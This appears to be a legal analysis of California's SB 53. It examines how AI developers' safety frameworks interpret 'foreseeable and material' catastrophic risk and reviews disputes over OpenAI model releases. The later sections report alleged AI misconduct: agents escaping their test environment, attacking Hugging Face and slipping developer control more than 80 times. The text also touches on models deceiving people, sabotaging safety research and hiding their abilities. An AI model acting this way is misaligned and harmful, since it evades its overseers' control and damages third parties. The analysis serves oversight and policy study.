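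In other respects, the companies cover more than SB 53 does. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all assess harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns, which is not on the act's list of conduct. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also cover cyberattacks by people who use a model as a tool, which the act leaves out. Meta includes mass fraud, although the losses from thousands of scams might not count as "a single incident" under the act.

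Meta's approach to loss of control avoids much of the difficulty with foreseeability. Meta writes that many of the possible harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable", so it does not try to list them. Instead, it aims to prevent the failure of important controls, such as losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it afterwards, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow such a failure. This is a sensible way to manage a danger that nobody can describe in detail. A court applying SB 53 would still have to decide whether a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties existed, and might want evidence for Meta's assumption.

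### From a test score to a conclusion

Developers use capability thresholds instead of estimating how likely a disaster is. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the release of a dangerous rival model does not change the baseline.

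OpenAI cannot ask novices to make a weapon, so it runs proxy tests before deployment. It decides in advance which score would suggest that a model may have reached the middle tier. For example, if that score were 60% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, a score of 45% would help rule out that tier.

A score of 70% would not prove that the model had reached the tier, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through real laboratory work. OpenAI would look at further evidence, such as whether human experts could get dangerous help from the model, or a test by an outside evaluator, and then make what it calls a "holistic judgment". If doubt remained, it might still treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as it says it has done before "out of an abundance of caution".

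OpenAI may still deploy a model that reaches the tier if, after adding safeguards, it judges the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels". Crossing a threshold therefore does not mean the company expects a disaster. In February 2026, for example, Fortune reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity.

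The published procedure does not produce a figure for the chance of an attack. If the number of would-be attackers rose from one a year to ten, the risk would rise roughly tenfold, but the model's score would stay the same.

A low score is still useful evidence, because a model that cannot help novices at all adds almost nothing to the risk from novices, however many want to attack. But OpenAI's lowest tier includes models that give "minor uplift" or lower barriers for experts. Few experts want to commit mass murder, but those who do need less help, so a model in the lowest tier could contribute to an attack that kills 60 people, and the tier does not measure how likely that is.

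Google says it will deem the risk acceptable for further development and deployment if a model reaches none of the framework's capability thresholds, because such a model should not be able to contribute substantially to a serious disaster. In practice, the capability threshold serves as the test of whether a risk is "material".

Above a threshold, the companies' conclusions are harder to translate into the act's terms. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels" for release. That could mean that the remaining risk was too small to be material, or that it was material and Meta considered it worth taking. SB 53 allows both, but if a court counted risk after safeguards, the model would still pose a catastrophic risk under the act only in the second case.

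### Does any framework give a probability?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not attach a probability to any threshold in their published frameworks, and neither does Anthropic in its voluntary policy. None of the five companies states in these documents how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to become material.

The thresholds contain some numbers, which measure abilities. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. One of Meta's hacking scenarios involves software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. A company can check figures like these against experience, unlike an estimate of the chance of an epidemic.

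Anthropic comes closest to discussing likelihood in its recommendations for the industry. It says that a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This standard compares the danger with and without the model but does not set a limit. For example, Anthropic does not specify whether a doubling of the likelihood from one in a million to two in a million would be significant.

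Two companies say they estimate probabilities. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If it follows its framework, it should have at least rough internal estimates, which the Attorney General could presumably seek in a lawsuit.

xAI also promises to estimate probability and severity, but concedes that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict. Its passage on residual risk is almost identical to one that OpenAI had published a month earlier, and both companies say that they "review the risk tiers" for each category. OpenAI sets out its tiers over several pages. xAI's document contains none, so a reader cannot tell what xAI would review.

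### How an outside study scored the companies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organization, published scores for the frameworks of twelve AI companies. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored each company on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

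The researchers also calculated that a company using the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues would have given credit for a precise verbal condition, even without numbers.

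Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They focused on set categories, such as weapons and hacking, and did not define a process for finding other risks. Under SB 53, their frameworks could leave out risks that a reasonable developer would have foreseen if it had looked.

The percentages reflect whether a commitment appeared in a document, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A careful company with a vague framework could therefore score lower than a careless one that promised a lot. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, and say that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. These limits matter less for SB 53 than they would for a ranking of how safe the companies are, because the act relies on what companies put in writing.

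All five large developers have published new documents or versions since the study, and some of the changes address its criticisms. The median score in the study for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Meta now makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out risk assessments, and it plans workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes. Google has added more detail about how it decides that a risk is acceptable. The developers have changed less on risk tolerance, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI still rely on the word "acceptable" without a measurable limit.

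In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggested that the companies were moving in different directions. Anthropic again received the highest overall grade, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The index covers much more than frameworks, and xAI's new document probably appeared too late to affect its grade.

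## Can a developer define a risk out of the law?

A developer cannot change SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk by writing a narrower one into its framework. If a risk is foreseeable and material and meets the rest of the definition, the act covers it. But the developer applies the definition first, usually in private, and wrongly excluding a risk has consequences only if someone discovers the error and the Attorney General can prove it. That leaves a developer several ways to exclude a risk, some legally safer than others.

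### High thresholds and missing threats

A company could set its capability thresholds too high. For example, its framework might require a full biological assessment only if a model can guide a complete novice through making a virus. A model that could guide a biology graduate would then not require the assessment, even if it created a substantial chance of an attack that killed 60 people.

SB 53 lets each company choose its thresholds, but their purpose is to identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a framework breaks the law if its threshold misses such models. To win, the state would have to show that a model below the threshold could pose a foreseeable and material risk, and the case would depend on the meaning of "foreseeable" and "material", which the law does not define. A threshold stated in deaths would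 be easier to challenge. For example, a framework that covered only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would clearly leave out attacks that kill 51 to 999.

A company could also leave out a whole threat, for example by covering weapons and hacking but not loss of control. That omission would be hard to defend, because the Legislature named loss of control in finding (j), and a framework must address the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. Less familiar threats are easier to omit. Autonomous extortion is on the act's list of conduct but not in finding (j), so a company might argue that nobody could have foreseen a model extorting hospitals on a scale that causes deaths. Each test result or incident suggesting that a model could do this would weaken the argument.

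### Risk before and after safeguards

Whether a risk is material can depend on whether the company counts its safeguards. Suppose a model would have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe without safeguards (the inherent risk), and its filters reduce that to 1 in 100,000 (the residual risk). If a court set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, only the inherent risk would be material. A company that counted only residual risk could conclude that its model posed no catastrophic risk and that it had no safeguards against catastrophic risk to describe.

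That reasoning is circular, because the risk is low only with the safeguards in place. If effective safeguards exempted a danger from the act, the public would learn the least about the most important safeguards. The framework duty also refers to *capabilities* that could pose a catastrophic risk, and filtering a model's answers does not remove the capability. A company should therefore use inherent risk to decide what to assess and which safeguards to describe.

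Residual risk suits a claim about a finished product better. The definition refers to what a developer's activity "will materially contribute" to, and when a developer releases a model with filters, the activity is releasing the filtered model. If the company says that the released model poses no catastrophic risk, most readers will assume that it has counted the filters, but it would still be wise for the company to say so.

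Even an estimate of residual risk has to include the chance that the safeguards fail. In the example, suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers find a reliable way around the filters. The residual risk is then 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 9,200. That is about 11 times the first estimate and above the cut-off.

Safeguards also reduce risk only while they are switched on. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while it trains and experiments with models. SB 53's definition covers development as well as deployment. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could not rely on the filters in its public products when it estimates the risk from those experiments. A company that lets anyone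 download a model's weights has a similar problem, since users may be able to remove the safeguards.

### Not looking

A company that never tests for a danger has no alarming result to disclose. On the objective reading of "foreseeable", a danger can be foreseeable even if the company didn't know about it. But not testing could help the company argue that the risk wasn't "material", because the state would have little evidence of how large it was.

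SB 53 requires no particular test beyond those a company's own framework promises. But a company could mislead the public by saying it has "no evidence" of a danger without adding that it never looked for any.

Failing to monitor a model raises the same problem as failing to test it. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew of the danger, but if it missed them, a court would have to ask whether a reasonable developer would have noticed.

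OpenAI might answer that its monitoring was normal for the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court could treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but it does not have to let an industry set its own standard, as the medical consent cases show.

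Outsiders will struggle to detect this kind of omission. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An employee can point to a company's promise if it skips a promised test, but may have no document to leak if nobody ever proposed the test.

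### Information that anyone can find

The exclusion for publicly accessible information protects a company whose model repeats a textbook, but it offers much less protection when the model tailors advice to one person's situation. Suppose a user's virus culture keeps dying, and the model works out from a photograph which step went wrong. A textbook may explain the general principle, but no public source contains that diagnosis in substantially similar form.

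The exclusion is harder to apply if a model gathers steps from 40 scientific papers and arranges them into a working protocol. The better reading compares the whole protocol with what people could find elsewhere, because the act refers to the *form* of the information and an attacker may not know how to arrange the steps. The company could argue instead that "the information" means each separate fact, all of which were already public.

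The exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, so it offers no defense if a model carries out a cyberattack or evades its developer's control. It may also become harder to apply, because the public source must be something other than a foundation model, and a growing share of web pages contain text from chatbots.

### Rewriting the framework

A company can drop a commitment that becomes inconvenient, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not specify what counts as a good justification, so "our competitors have released similar models" might be enough. ARI objects that this lets a company quickly discard a commitment "even at the expense of public safety".

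If the company skips a promised test in March, deleting the promise in April does not erase the violation. Its justification for the change must also be honest, because it is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If staff had reported that a test worked well but delayed releases, the company could not safely say it dropped the test because the test was useless.

The act does not explicitly settle which rules bind a company during the 30-day period. A company might adopt weaker rules on Monday, release a model under them on Tuesday and publish them four weeks later. The published framework should bind the company until a new one replaces it, because otherwise nobody outside the company could know which promises were in force.

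### Could a company do "essentially nothing"?

In November 2025, ARI argued that Congress should not adopt SB 53 as a national standard. It said nothing in the act prevents a big AI company from saying that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It added that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use.

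If that second point is right, a company has less reason to define a risk out of the law, because it can admit the risk and keep the model on the market. But admitting the risk might trigger safeguards that the company promised in its framework, or provide evidence against it in a lawsuit under another law.

The "essentially nothing" argument is slightly overstated. A company's opinion that a risk is unimportant does not make the risk immaterial, and a developer that openly refused in its framework to assess catastrophic risk would probably violate the act.

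A company could cover the act's ten framework topics very thinly. It might promise one inexpensive test a year, a short internal review and no outside assessors, and then keep those promises. The Attorney General would have difficulty finding a violation, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for tests or safeguards. The company also would not violate the ban on false statements if it described its weak program accurately.

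Unfortunately, because a company must follow its own framework, each promise it adds is also one more it can break. A company that commits to 50 tests and runs 49 has violated its framework, while one that commits to a single test and runs it has not.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, defends flexibility as an answer to the evidence dilemma, because SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules. Since working on the report, one writer has moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

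The dilemma is a good reason not to write a particular biology test into a statute, since the best methods for measuring a risk may change every few months and the test could be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker reason to let companies decide how likely a mass killing must be before they assess it, because the public's view of which risks matter probably changes much more slowly.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: one condition or two?

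The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 is a useful test of these arguments. The watchdog alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards were meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

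OpenAI replied that it had to apply these safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

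OpenAI treated uncertainty about its model's hacking ability differently from uncertainty about its autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence of high hacking ability but treated the model as high-risk because it could not rule that out. OpenAI also had no definitive test for autonomy, yet it concluded from proxies that the model was not autonomous enough to require the extra safeguards. The evidence on autonomy may have been stronger. But if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it might have had to add the safeguards.

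The dispute therefore turned on whether a promise in OpenAI's own framework had one condition or two, and not on the qualifier.

The case also suggests that reinterpreting a framework, as OpenAI did in the model's safety report, is easier than rewriting it. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its framework nor updated it before the release. OpenAI did not need to publish a justification if the safety report only clarified the framework, but if the report added a new condition, that was arguably a material modification, for which the act required a new version and a justification.

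The Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December, no public finding or penalty over the release appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because, in Johnston's view, SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. Johnston's criticism supports ARI's complaint about weak standards, but the episode also shows that a company's own commitments can expose it to an accusation even if no one proves a catastrophic risk.

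### Astra: where were the risk tiers?

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model one of three risk tiers in each category, and the tier would determine which safeguards applied.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for its major releases since May, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Without the tiers, outsiders could not tell which safeguards OpenAI had promised for these models.

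OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had published assessments of the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest category. OpenAI described the newer framework as an explanation of how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements.

That answer is fairly persuasive for hacking, because a company that puts its model in the most dangerous category is not hiding the risk, even if it uses the wrong label. The answer is less persuasive for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

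Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on what it did in private. If it never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework, and a court would not need to consider the qualifier. If it assigned them but did not publish them, the state would have to show that either the framework or the act required publication.

The qualifier could matter to that second question because the act requires summaries only of assessments of *catastrophic* risk. OpenAI should still have to summarize its assessment of loss of control even if it found no foreseeable and material risk, since the requirement covers reassuring assessments too. It would have a better argument for not summarizing its assessment of harmful manipulation, which is not on the act's list of conduct. The act alone would not require that summary, although OpenAI's framework might.

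No court or regulator appears to have ruled on these accusations either. In both disputes, the Midas Project relied mainly on OpenAI's promises. A company whose framework was vaguer or had no tiers would have been harder to accuse.

### The Attorney General's investigation

The Attorney General can demand internal records that a watchdog cannot. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and around the end of that month served OpenAI with a subpoena for more detail on the security of its models and the risks they pose. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with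 California laws.

Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta sued OpenAI in the Superior Court in San Francisco on November 16. The complaint accuses the company of thwarting the investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

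The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, so the state can use it to enforce other statutes. The state could raise a violation of SB 53 in the case that way, though neither of the cited laws requires one.

The complaint alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Courts in the negligence cases favor this broad approach to foreseeability, which does not require OpenAI to have predicted which company its agents would attack. If the court hearing this complaint accepts it, the Attorney General could cite the ruling in a later case under SB 53. The ruling would be less useful for proving that a risk was "material", because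 the harm in this case was far below the severity floor.

One new allegation does bear on materiality. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If, for illustration, one such event in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, 80 of them would carry a combined risk of about 1 in 125. Some of the 80 events may have been trivial, but a developer with such a record could not treat loss of control as purely theoretical.

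The investigation partly addresses ARI's complaint that nobody verifies what companies do. The state can use subpoenas and lawsuits to obtain facts that SB 53 does not require a company to publish. But this process is slow, and the investigation began only after another company had discovered an attack, so it is a poor substitute for routine checks on dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

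### Who can change the test?

Of the public bodies with a role under SB 53, only the Legislature can change the phrase "foreseeable and material", and only courts can give it a binding interpretation.

| Body | Power | Effect on "foreseeable and material" |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Amend the act | Can define, replace or delete the words |
| Courts | Interpret the act in a lawsuit | Can settle the meaning, if a case depends on it |
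| Attorney General | Investigate, sue and settle | Can argue for a reading but cannot impose it on the industry |
| Department of Technology | Recommend changes to three other definitions every year | No direct effect |
| Cal OES | Accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | No direct effect |

The yearly review, which ARI describes as covering "key definitions", does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. If the Department of Technology persuaded the Legislature to broaden "frontier model", more companies would have to assess catastrophic risks, but the same risks would count as catastrophic. The act does not forbid the department from also commenting on the "foreseeable and material" qualifier, but the Legislature did not ask it to.

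Cal OES has no express power to change the reporting thresholds either. It could still use its forms to ask developers what they treat as a material risk. The law would not clearly require them to answer, but the Legislature might learn from the replies how much their interpretations differ.

A settlement could have a quicker effect. If Bonta settled a case under SB 53 on condition that the developer publish its reading of "material", other companies might adopt the same reading to avoid a lawsuit. The settlement would not bind them, and terms written for one company could suit others badly.

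### Would the proposed remedies work?

ARI proposes minimum standards, and in 2025 it cited New York's RAISE Act as an example. The version the legislature had passed by then required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and barred them from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. With a rule like that, California could act against a company that honestly described a very weak safety program. But if the standard applied only to catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, a company could still argue that a danger was immaterial and so not covered.

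Rulemaking could address the definition more directly. ARI wants a federal agency to have authority to adjust which models, developers, framework elements and incidents a national law covers. To clarify "material", the agency would also need authority over which *risks* the law covers, which ARI's list does not include. It could then presume that a risk is material once a model reaches a certain capability, and let the developer rebut the presumption with evidence. The agency would have to set the capability level itself, because companies would have a reason to set it high. Such a rule would avoid some of the false precision of a numerical cut-off, and the agency could update it faster than the Legislature could amend a statute.

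The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could have found out whether OpenAI assigned the missing risk tiers. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have checked whether staff had always read the framework as having two conditions or adopted that reading only as the release approached.

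Audits are less useful when a developer's framework is weak from the start. If auditors may check only whether a developer kept its promises, they will approve one that promised little and kept to it. To stop a developer from excluding a risk, auditors would also need authority to question its thresholds and its reading of "material", and a standard for judging both.

California's latest proposal, AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, combines several of these remedies. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, which the bill would define as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier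 AI research and development. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about it.

The required assessments would make it harder for a company to avoid addressing a danger by never looking for it. The evaluators might also notice a high threshold or an omitted threat before anyone was hurt. The bill would also expand incident reporting to cover loss-of-control events like those of the summer. Developers would have to report them within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, even if it was still disputed how much the danger had increased.

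AB 1 would also count recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill would lower the computing threshold for models from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Both changes would widen the law, but neither would define how likely a danger must be to count as material.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention any change to "foreseeable and material". If the definition keeps those words without explaining them, a developer and its state-assigned evaluator could agree that a model has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of causing a mass killing, and still disagree about whether the law requires the developer to do anything about it.

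Mowshowitz reports that Bonta and the state's Department of Justice are co-sponsoring AB 1 and Senator Josh Becker's SB 27. SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies can devote to AI research and development and require them to spend a minimum amount on safety and security. An official can check computing power and spending without predicting a disaster, so companies would find it harder to avoid these rules by calling a risk immaterial. The rules would also restrict companies far more than SB 53 does, including companies whose models turn out to be safe.
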